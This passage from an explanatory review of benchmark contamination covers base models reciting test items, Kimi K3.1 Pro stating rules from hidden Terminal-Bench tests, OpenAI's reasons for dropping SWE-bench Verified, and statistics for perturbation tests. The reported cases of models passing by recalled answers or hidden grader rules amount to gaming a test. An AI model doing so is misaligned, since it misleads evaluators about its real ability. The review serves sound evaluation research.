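Only about a tenth of positions change, so checking every one would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues choose 16 positions per document from the wording it shares with the excerpts, so an audit of 100 documents takes 3,200 queries. On the 11 base models, their test had an AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.732 for a test of verbatim continuation.

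The unseen datasets behind these results were all newer than the models, so they may also differ from the seen ones in topic and style. Lau and colleagues argue that such differences wouldn't easily explain why relevant excerpts make predictions worse. But they also say that the score measures how similar a dataset is to the training data, and that ordinary training and validation sets from one source are badly suited to testing the score because they share so much wording. A benchmark's test questions might therefore look contaminated if a developer trained on its official practice questions, as is normally allowed, even if none of the test questions had leaked.

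The audit also failed on the commercial models that evaluators most want to check. On Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets the models had probably seen scored about the same as datasets from 2026. MMLU scored no higher than the new datasets on any of the five commercial models tested, although its questions have been public for years. This is partly because these models already predict familiar text well without help, so the excerpts have few errors to correct and the score depends on a handful of positions.

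### When a model recites the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), a study of four publicly released base models, provided much stronger evidence of leakage. The paper uses "benchleaking" to mean that a benchmark's test items have entered the training data.

To test a base model, evaluators usually show it a few solved questions followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern. They normally cut off the output after the answer, but the researchers let it run to a length limit. A base model will then invent more questions in the same format, though some of these models instead wrote out other questions from the same test set. After solving problem 66 of HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote problems 67 to 70 in order, each with the benchmark's own solution, and reproduced the misspelling "examble".

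A leak counted only if the model wrote the complete question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer together, word for word apart from capital letters and spacing. Paraphrases didn't count, and neither did working programs that differed from the benchmark's own solution. The researchers also excluded every question that appeared in the prompt, so the model received no part of what it had to reproduce, unlike in the half-question test.

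They applied this to 20 benchmarks and then calculated what they call an Anti-Hack score. It treats every reproduced item as wrong but still divides by the total number of items:

Anti-Hack score = correct answers to items the model did not reproduce / all items

| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
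| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE went from first place to last. It wrote out 158 of HumanEval's 164 problems with their solutions, so they were very likely in its training data. This doesn't show how they got there. Such leaks can be accidental, as the GPQA leak in Soofi S was.

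Matches can arise without a leak. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other. All four models reproduced between 12% and 15% of it. The researchers warn that these matches are not evidence of leakage, but the Anti-Hack averages deduct them anyway. They account for more than a third of the small losses of the DeepSeek and Tencent models, which makes those two look slightly more contaminated than the evidence supports. The effect on ERNIE's 16.6-point loss is negligible.

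The Anti-Hack score is also not an estimate of what a model would have scored without the leak, because it might have answered some of the reproduced questions correctly anyway. Dividing the Anti-Hack score by the share of items that ERNIE did not reproduce gives its accuracy on those items:

| Benchmark | Reproduced | Ordinary score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on items not reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
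| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86.5% |
| GPQA | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% |

The GPQA row is the most informative. ERNIE correctly answered about 76% of the questions it reproduced and 50% of the others, while the other three models scored between 47% and 51% on the whole benchmark. If the reproduced questions are no easier than the rest, the leak added about 9 points to ERNIE's GPQA score, much less than the 26 points that the Anti-Hack score removes. Only six HumanEval problems were not reproduced, which is too few for any estimate.

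ERNIE may also have seen the items it didn't reproduce. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* states that finding no match doesn't show that the training data were clean. On MMLU, the output limit was only 256 tokens, which leaves room for very few further questions. A model trained on paraphrases, as Soofi S was, might recite nothing word for word. The strict rule also misses fairly obvious leaks. HumanEval+ pairs the questions from HumanEval with its own reference solutions, and ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions but only 6.1% together with those solutions. When the researchers required only the question to match, ERNIE's average fell further, to 60.93, and it still ranked last.

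### Rules the model was never given

An agent's reasoning can reveal that a test has leaked. Terminal-Bench checks an agent's work with tests that the agent cannot see. In one task, the agent has to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't specify how high or low each voice may go, but the hidden tests do. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was asked to list its instructions for this task, it included all four vocal ranges from the hidden tests.

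This study followed up a report by Schaeffer and Räuker of R40 Research, who had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. It gave both models one attempt at each task and used another language model to look for hidden rules that appeared in neither the instructions nor the output of the agent's tools. While working normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one such rule on 9 of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 on 1. When the researchers wrote the opening of each model's reasoning to get it to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one on 34 of 66 tasks, and Kimi K3 on 6 of 66.

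The lower counts are better evidence, because a model that has to list its instructions may make some up, and a few guesses will be right. Some hidden rules are easy to guess, such as the conventional ranges of choral singers, which a model could have learned from any harmony textbook. The automatic judge may also have made mistakes, so Schaeffer and Räuker call their findings candidates. But guessing doesn't easily explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules so much more often than its predecessor, or why the model went on applying a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it. (MaxxBench applies a similar idea to 89 programming tasks by changing their requirements or starting code.) The method would also miss a model that uses a hidden rule without stating it.

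### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that had become a standard measure of coding ability. For each problem, the model gets a description of a fault and the code from before programmers fixed it, and hidden tests check the model's repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests, which lower scores, and leakage, which raises them.

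Faulty tests make models look worse than they are. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need, such as a particular function name not mentioned in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500.

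To check for leakage, which makes models look better, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for 15 turns per problem, trying different ways to get them to recall the problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the repair, including the line numbers, when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5 had the correct repair in front of it and might have revealed it through its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such hints.

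The two faults also interact, because when a test requires a function name that the description doesn't mention, a good programmer will usually fail it but a model that remembers the original repair can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django, a popular web framework, had introduced it around version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes, which many programmers read, so it isn't proof that the model had seen the benchmark problem.

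OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it during training. The evidence supports dropping the benchmark, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model could recall, so it can't say how much leakage raised any model's score. It recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases of leakage and no model reproduced a complete fix.

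### What post-training does to the evidence

Recitation is easiest to get from a base model, because an assistant has learned to answer the question and stop. Lau and colleagues had this problem when they tried to get Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue documents. When they supplied the beginning of the reply but no extra excerpts, 93% of the continuations were still in the voice of an assistant, and the models produced the document's next token at only about 1% of positions. The audit could therefore detect nothing, whatever the two models had seen. Some companies no longer let customers write the beginning of a reply for their newer models, which makes this method impossible on those models.

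Traces of earlier training can survive post-training if the model will still continue a text. Lau and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further on example answers, and in some cases also on pairs of better and worse answers. The AUC stayed at 0.968 for two Pythia models, rose slightly for two others, and fell only for OLMo 7B, from 0.910 to 0.859.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which developers use to train reasoning models, could hide a leak more effectively. The model writes its own solution and is rewarded if the final answer is right. If a test question gets into this stage, the model may learn to answer it without ever seeing the benchmark's worked solution, so the probability it assigns to that solution need not rise. If the base model had already memorised the worked solution, reinforcement learning may make the original wording less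 probable by teaching the model to write long reasoning of its own. Ruan and colleagues found that accuracy and the probability of a reference solution can move separately, although they trained on worked examples rather than rewards. Methods such as Min-K% could therefore miss a question that the model had practised many times.

A model's written reasoning can also expose a leak, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But several companies show customers only a summary of the reasoning or none of it, which may leave an outside evaluator with little to examine except the answers.

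## What does it show when a score falls after the questions are changed?

An evaluator who can see only a model's answers can still change the benchmark questions and score the model again. The score should fall if the model relied on remembered answers, and stay about the same if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. This test works only if the new questions require the same ability and are no harder, which is difficult to guarantee.

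The evaluator should settle on the kind of change before seeing any results. Anyone who tries twenty kinds and reports the most harmful one will probably find a fall, even if only chance separates the scores. For each of n questions, let aᵢ be the model's score on the original and bᵢ its score on the changed version. Each score is 1 or 0, or the share of correct answers if the model tries several times. Then:

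- fall on question i: dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ
- average fall: D = (1/n) × Σ dᵢ
- standard error of D = √[Σ (dᵢ − D)² / (n(n − 1))]
- 95% interval: D ± 1.96 standard errors

Suppose a model answers 320 of 400 original questions correctly and 300 of the changed ones. It gets 280 questions right in both versions, 40 only in the original and 20 only in the changed version. The score falls by (40 − 20)/400, or 5 points, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 8.8 points. Treating the two scores as separate samples would give a standard error of 2.9 points and an interval that includes zero. Comparing the two versions of each question gives a smaller standard error because a hard question tends to be hard in both versions, and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty.

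The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not from the choice of how to change them. Rewording the same 400 questions differently might produce a fall of 1 point or 10.

### Five kinds of change

| Change | Example | What a fall may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "How many are left?" becomes "What number remains?" | Reliance on the original wording |
| New names and numbers | Alice's 12 apples become Omar's 17 pears | Recall of the final answer, or a method that works only for some values |
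| Irrelevant addition | "Three of the apples are green" | A habit of using every number in the question |
| Changed requirement | A program must now give files lowercase names | Repetition of a familiar solution that no longer fits |
| Freshly written replica | A new question of the same kind and difficulty | Any advantage specific to the published questions |

Rewording a question leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a model that has memorised the answer may still give it. Changing the numbers can expose a memorised answer but not a memorised method. A replica test made of new questions can expose both, but its questions can't be paired with the originals. The evaluator therefore has to compare two separate samples, which takes more questions, and match their difficulty, which proved hard even for ImageNet.

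A large drop in score shows little if the two sets of questions are badly matched. On SciEval, a science benchmark, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the published physics questions but only 26% of those newly generated by a program. Fodor takes this as a sign of extensive contamination. However, the generated questions are based on physics formulas and mainly test calculation, while the published ones cover a wider range. GPT-4 was poor at unaided arithmetic, so the same gap could have appeared even if it had never seen the published questions.

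### School mathematics in 2024

The best-known replica is GSM1k. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, describe it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models, and matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. To check the match, they showed human volunteers four GSM8K problems and one new one. The volunteers picked out the new one about 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

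The final version of the paper reports falls of up to 8 points, and several model families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. With sets this large, the margin of error on a fall from 80% to 72% is about 3.3 points, so chance doesn't explain the largest falls. The scores of the leading models of the time fell little or not at all. Scores also tended to fall further for models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This supports memorisation as a partial explanation, but leaves most of the variation between models unexplained.

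Faults in GSM8K itself complicate the comparison. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues removed 110 of its 1,319 test questions as ambiguous or otherwise defective and corrected the answers to 10 more. When the official answer is wrong, a model that has memorised it gains a point that a model working out the right answer loses. If the replica has fewer such faults, a model that hasn't memorised GSM8K could score higher on the replica than on the original.

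For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, which gave them 50 test sets of 100 questions. Most of the 25 models did worse on average than on the original questions, and the drop ranged from less than a point for GPT-4o to about 9 points for one small model. Scores also varied between the 50 sets, by up to about 15 points for some models, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning.

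Much of this variation could be chance. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points. Across 50 such sets of questions, its best and worst scores will typically be about 18 points apart. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov make this objection in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). They add that the templates may allow larger numbers than the original questions contained, which would make the arithmetic harder.

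Irrelevant additions had a much larger effect. In one question, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. Additions like this lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview by 17.5 points and that of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by more than 65. These falls are too large to be due to chance, but memorisation of GSM8K may not be the cause. School problems rarely mention a number that doesn't matter, and a pupil might assume that the small kiwis were meant to be left out. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the questions to people, so we don't know how much harder the additions would make the questions for them.

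### Rewording MMLU

*Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector (C-BOD), an automatic rewording test. It uses a language model to reword each question, with the aim of keeping the meaning the same. A paired test (McNemar's) then compares how many questions the tested model gets right only in the original wording with how many it gets right only in the new wording. On MMLU, the scores of 26 models fell by an average of 2.15%, and the difference was statistically significant for 20 of them. More accurate models tended to lose more, which Cohen-Inger and colleagues interpret as a possible sign that these models rely more on fixed wording.

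MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so even a small fall in score can be statistically significant. If rewording the questions changed whether the model answered correctly on 10% of them, the margin of error on the change in score would be only about half a percentage point.

Faulty rewordings could also produce much the same pattern. Suppose 3% of the new versions are too badly worded to answer, and models guess among the four options on those. A model with 90% accuracy would lose 0.03 × (90 − 25), or about 2 points, while a model with 40% accuracy would lose less than half a point. An error rate of 3% is plausible, since human annotators rejected a comparable share of automatically checked rewordings in the study by Faghih and colleagues. To test for this, an evaluator could have people check the questions that models got right only in the original wording.

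### Comparing a model's fall with other models' falls

If the changed questions are harder for everyone, other models should do worse on them too. ConStat, a method from Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), uses this to correct for difficulty. It fits a curve, h, that predicts reference models' scores on the benchmark from their scores on a second set of questions, then calculates

excess score of model M = M's benchmark score − h(M's score on the second set)

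An excess well above zero means M does better on the benchmark than expected from its score on the second set of questions. ConStat estimates the uncertainty in the excess by repeatedly resampling the data. The second set can be a reworded copy of the benchmark, new questions from the same source, or a different benchmark for the same ability, depending on how broadly the evaluator wants the score to generalize. Dekoninck and colleagues found large excesses for several popular models, including some from the Mistral, Llama and Yi families. They call this contamination, but it is closer to overfitting, because a score can be inflated this way even if no test item leaked.

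A newer pair of benchmarks shows how the calculation works. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a new version of the company's test of whether an AI's code is good enough to merge into a real project. The new tasks are harder by design: their reference solutions change 67% more files than those in version 1.1, and the codebases are 25% larger. The scores were:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall |
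|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |

Every model's score fell, as expected on harder tasks. A straight line fitted to the first five models' scores predicts each one's old score from its new score to within about 0.6 points. For SWE-2, the line predicts an old score of 46.5%, which is 3.5 points below its actual old score. This excess is much smaller than its raw fall of 26 points, most of which the added difficulty can explain.

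The remaining 3.5 points don't show that SWE-2 overfitted version 1.1. The calculation uses only five reference models and ignores the sampling error in every score. SWE-2 may also be relatively weak on large codebases, whatever it was trained on. ConStat also can only compare models with one another. If all the reference models had overfitted the benchmark to the same degree, that inflation would be part of the curve and would count as normal.

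### DeepSWE and MaxxBench

DeepSWE is a programming benchmark that the company Datacurve launched in May 2026. According to Epoch AI, a research group, it has 113 tasks from 91 active open-source projects in five programming languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so the solutions aren't in the projects' public code. Each task has a hand-written checking program that tests what the code does rather than how it is written. This avoids one fault of SWE-bench Verified, where some tests required a particular function name.

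At launch, scores on DeepSWE ranged from 70% for GPT-5.5 to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* suggests that some mid-tier models had overperformed on easier, potentially contaminated benchmarks. But a weak programmer could also solve 39% of an easier set of tasks and none of a harder one. Because DeepSWE is not a matched replica of SWE-bench Pro, the difference between the two scores can't show which explanation is right.

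Writing a benchmark's tasks from scratch protects against prior practice by models trained before its release, but later models may have practised on the published tasks or close copies. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published on 20 October 2026, checks for this by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updating the reference solutions and tests. Even small changes, such as requiring lowercase filenames, sharply reduced many agents' scores.

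*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison for two models, using the same harness for both versions. The researchers ran each original task four times and each changed task twice:

| Model | 89 original tasks | 89 changed tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |

The changed tasks are unlikely to have been in Kimi's training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the model's release on 23 October, three days after MaxxBench came out. The original tasks had been available for about five months by then.

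The paper gives no margins of error, but the number of runs implies a 95% margin of at most about 8 points on each fall for these 89 tasks. Variation between runs therefore probably doesn't explain either fall. A claim about programming tasks in general needs a wider margin, because another 89 tasks might give a different result. If each model always solved or always failed a given task, and its results on the two versions were unrelated, the margin would be about 12 points for Kimi and 13 for DeepSeek. The results on the two versions are probably related, which would make the margins smaller.

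The two falls differ by only 2.5 points, well within the margin of error. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the model that had stated hidden test rules on Terminal-Bench, but these results don't show that it depended more on familiar tasks than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did. Kimi still solved more of the changed tasks.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* interprets the falls as possible overfitting to specific tasks and distinguishes two causes. A developer may train on the test items, or may tune a model to the benchmark without using them ("benchmaxxing"), for example by generating similar tasks or guessing what the grader rewards. Either could produce falls like these, but so could a change that made the tasks harder. If the tasks did become harder, one would expect two models to show similar falls.

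### Harder tasks and stricter tests

A change to the grading alone can lower a score by as much as MaxxBench did. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on code that 30 leading agents had already submitted. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 solutions that the original tests had accepted. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. The code was the same, so the fall doesn't show how the agents would respond to an unfamiliar task. Since MaxxBench has new tests as well as new requirements, the change in grading may have caused some of its falls too.

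New tasks may also contain undiscovered mistakes. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) lists 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 that needed repairs for the next version, such as fixes to the instructions, tests and time limits. Every model fails a task with an impossible requirement. If 5% of MaxxBench's changed tasks were impossible and their originals were not, a model that solved 80% of the originals would lose about 4 points for that reason alone.

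Scores near zero cause the opposite problem, because a model that fails the original tasks can't score lower on the changed ones. *RealSWE* (2026) rewrites programming tasks as the kind of request a real user would make. The researchers considered using DeepSWE, but only 19 of its tasks were suitable, and DeepSeek V4 Pro-preview, the best of four models, solved none of them even with the original instructions. The researchers used SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro instead.

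Testing people can help show whether a change has made the tasks harder. If programmers who have seen neither version solve 80% of the original tasks and 65% of the changed ones in the same time, a similar fall in a model's score is no evidence of overfitting. This check is imperfect because a change may be trivial for a person and hard for a model. Another check is to test a model released before the original tasks were published. GPT-5.5's developers had already released it when Datacurve launched DeepSWE, so they can't have trained that version on the published tasks. If it also lost about 15 points on MaxxBench, the changed tasks would probably be harder for models in general. If it lost only 2 points, familiarity with DeepSWE would better explain why newer models' scores fell.

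### Fragile skill or memory?

A score may fall because the model has a skill that works only under some conditions, rather than because it memorized the benchmark, even when the change makes the questions no harder for people. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* with a simple problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, since Alice is a sister too. They used four versions that differed only in the numbers, all of which were seven or lower.

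GPT-4's accuracy was close to zero on one version and close to 100% on another, with 60 attempts at each. The pattern was similar with three sets of instructions, including one that told the model to think carefully. Newer reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did better on average, but their accuracy also varied strongly between versions of such problems.

The researchers then asked easier questions about the same family: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. Models answered these reliably for all four sets of numbers, so the failures aren't explained by difficulty in reading the numbers, adding them or understanding the word "sister". The last question is especially useful because its answer is M + 1, the same as in the original problem.

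These controls show that the models' skill at the full problem was fragile, but not that they had memorised some versions of it. A model that follows a wrong rule can get the right answer for some numbers by accident. For example, a model that returns the number of brothers will be correct whenever Alice has one more brother than sisters. Its score would change with the numbers even if it had never seen a problem of this kind.

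To separate fragile skill from an effect of the published benchmark, an evaluator can make the same changes to questions that were never public:

excess fall = fall on public questions − fall on private questions

If public and private questions are changed in the same way, a model with a fragile skill should score lower on both sets, while one that has memorised the public questions should drop further on those. Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025) come close to this comparison in *Saving SWE-Bench*, where they rewrote formal bug reports as the kind of request that programmers type to a coding assistant. They estimated that the original versions of public benchmarks overstated some models' abilities by more than 50%, compared with about 10% to 16% for a private benchmark. This is consistent with the models having seen the public tasks before, but the private benchmark was in a different programming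 language, C#, so the two sets may also have differed in other ways.

A benchmark's creators could remove most of these doubts by writing two versions of every task, publishing one chosen at random, and keeping the other private. Across many tasks, neither group would be systematically harder, and a fragile skill should affect both about equally. If later models did better on the published versions by more than chance would explain, publication would be the likely cause. The experiment could not distinguish leaked test items from practice on similar tasks, but both would be effects of the benchmark being public.

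Failed attempts can also help explain why a score fell. With a task like those in MaxxBench, an evaluator can run the original tests on code that fails the new ones. If the code passes the original tests, the agent has solved the old task and ignored the change. The agent could have remembered a solution or overlooked a detail in the instructions. To help distinguish these explanations, the evaluator could compare how often this happens with how often the agent ignores similar details in private tasks. If the code fails both sets of tests for an unrelated reason, it is poor evidence of memorisation.

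### What a stable score rules out

If a score doesn't fall, that is good evidence that the model wasn't relying on whatever the evaluator changed. A model that does equally well with new numbers isn't reciting answers, but it may still have learned the one template that all the questions share. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the Alice problem, its performance went from zero to strong across the versions. An evaluator who tested it only with new numbers would have found a stable, high score, but couldn't have told from it whether the model had become better at reasoning about families or only at this problem.

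Changing the questions more can test more, but it makes a fall in the score harder to interpret. Two versions of the Alice problem with different numbers almost certainly require the same skill. A dispute over an inheritance differs from the Alice problem in its facts, vocabulary and law, and a model could fail because of any of them. The tests with the clearest results therefore stay close to the original questions.

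A small sample can also hide a real fall. If the average measured fall is zero and the margin of error is 4 points, the model could still have lost 3 points. To rule out a fall large enough to matter, the evaluator has to state in advance how large that is and collect enough questions to detect it.

The changed questions don't cover the other kinds of prompt a user may type. In the earlier example with two types of prompt, the first model could score 90% on every changed version of the type A questions and still fail most type B prompts.

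## Does practising for a test produce skill that carries over to other tasks?

A developer can raise a benchmark score considerably without showing the model a single test question. Suppose a programming benchmark asks for a function that turns a list of lists into one simple list. Between memorising the benchmark's solution and becoming a good programmer, a model could have practised several things:

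- the same problem in different words, for example from a web tutorial (a semantic duplicate)
- other problems of similar style and difficulty
- the format, in which a one-sentence description calls for a function that passes some tests
- the task the benchmark represents, which is writing short Python functions

Any of these could help with test questions the model has never seen, so the gain isn't just recall. But it may not extend to related work, such as finding a fault in a large program.

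### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about evaluation tasks during training. For example, some developers add instructions and answers to the text a base model learns from, or rewrite ordinary documents as questions and answers. Others try several mixtures of training data and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider all this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it makes models hard to compare.

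They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU's exam questions and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. To separate practice from sheer scale, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

- r is the accuracy expected from guessing.
- C is the amount of computation used to train the model, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing.
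- α is how quickly scores rise after that point.
- N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation.

Newer models led older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same practice and tested it again. The practice for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the newer models' lead was small and not statistically significant. The older models had gained much more from the practice, which suggests that the newer ones had already done plenty of it. Models trained with more computation still scored higher.

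Leaked test questions are unlikely to be the main cause of the newer models' lead on MMLU, because the lead depends on the format of the questions. ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, and HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, are normally scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each possible answer. The newer models had no clear lead on either. When the researchers listed the answers as options to choose from, as MMLU does, a lead about as large as the one on MMLU appeared. When they scored MMLU by comparing answer probabilities instead, the lead there disappeared. A model that had memorised the answers should have kept some advantage in both formats. The newer models were apparently better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing much more.

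Giving the models equal practice changed how they compared. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking of 56, and one moved 21. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how much the best scores at each level of computation had improved since November 2023. With equal practice, that improvement was about a sixth as large.

The other five-sixths can still be useful, because the adjustment measures what models could do after the same preparation, while users get whatever preparation the developer chose. Someone with a school mathematics problem benefits from a model that has already practised such problems, since they won't train an older model on 600,000 of them themselves. Skill at choosing between four listed options is less useful, because people seldom ask questions that way.

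In a larger follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt trained 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks' own practice questions before testing them. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of pairs on average after equal practice, compared with 76% before. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks had apparently come from uneven preparation.

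These results suggest that some models learn most tasks more readily than other models do. They don't show that practising one task improves another, because Zhang and colleagues gave each model separate practice for every benchmark. No model had more than 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. To use this method, evaluators need practice questions and permission to train the model, and they often have neither for a commercial model.

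### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

A developer may also train on the test task by accident, since a large enough collection of text will contain many of the same problems as a benchmark. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such overlap in the published training data of Olmo 3. They counted a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve its problem would be enough to solve the test problem, so harder problems that contain the test problem as one step also counted.

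The search had three stages:

1. The researchers computed embeddings for a random 1% of the pretraining text and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total.
2. For each test problem, they took 100 of the closest matches from each of five training datasets.
3. A language model judged whether each match was a semantic duplicate, and a stronger model rechecked those it accepted.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, and 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, did too.

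The result for MBPP is convincing but not very surprising. About 40% of a random sample of close matches were duplicates, and programmers have written functions to flatten lists many times. The CodeForces figure is less certain. Spiesberger and colleagues call it a lower bound, because they searched little of the pretraining text and their judge missed some duplicates in a hand-checked sample. But with 500 candidates per problem, a false positive rate of one in a thousand would make about 39% of the problems with no real duplicate appear to have one.

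Standard filters removed very few of these semantic duplicates. The best single method, which looks for shared runs of 50 characters, caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.27% of the MBPP duplicates. All the methods together caught 10.9% and 0.57%. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it cleaned its data when nearly all the semantic duplicates are still there.

Removing every duplicate would leave the training data with no examples of tasks such as flattening a list. A model trained on that data would be a worse programming assistant, and its score would be less informative about the model that people use.

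### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half to test how semantic duplicates affect scores. They trained Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves and, as a control, on a different benchmark meant to require a related ability.

The three benchmarks were MBPP, ZebraLogic and the murder-mystery part of MuSR. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house. In the MuSR mysteries, the model reads a long story and decides which of two suspects is guilty. Each story comes from a tree of clues, so the researchers could make a semantic duplicate by generating a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing clues that didn't affect the answer.

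| Training data | Score before | Practised half, after | Other half, after | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
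| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

Practising on one half of MuSR helped the model just as much on the other half. The model had never trained on those stories, so it must have learned something about solving this kind of mystery. The control score hardly changed, and Spiesberger and colleagues call this combination shallow generalisation.

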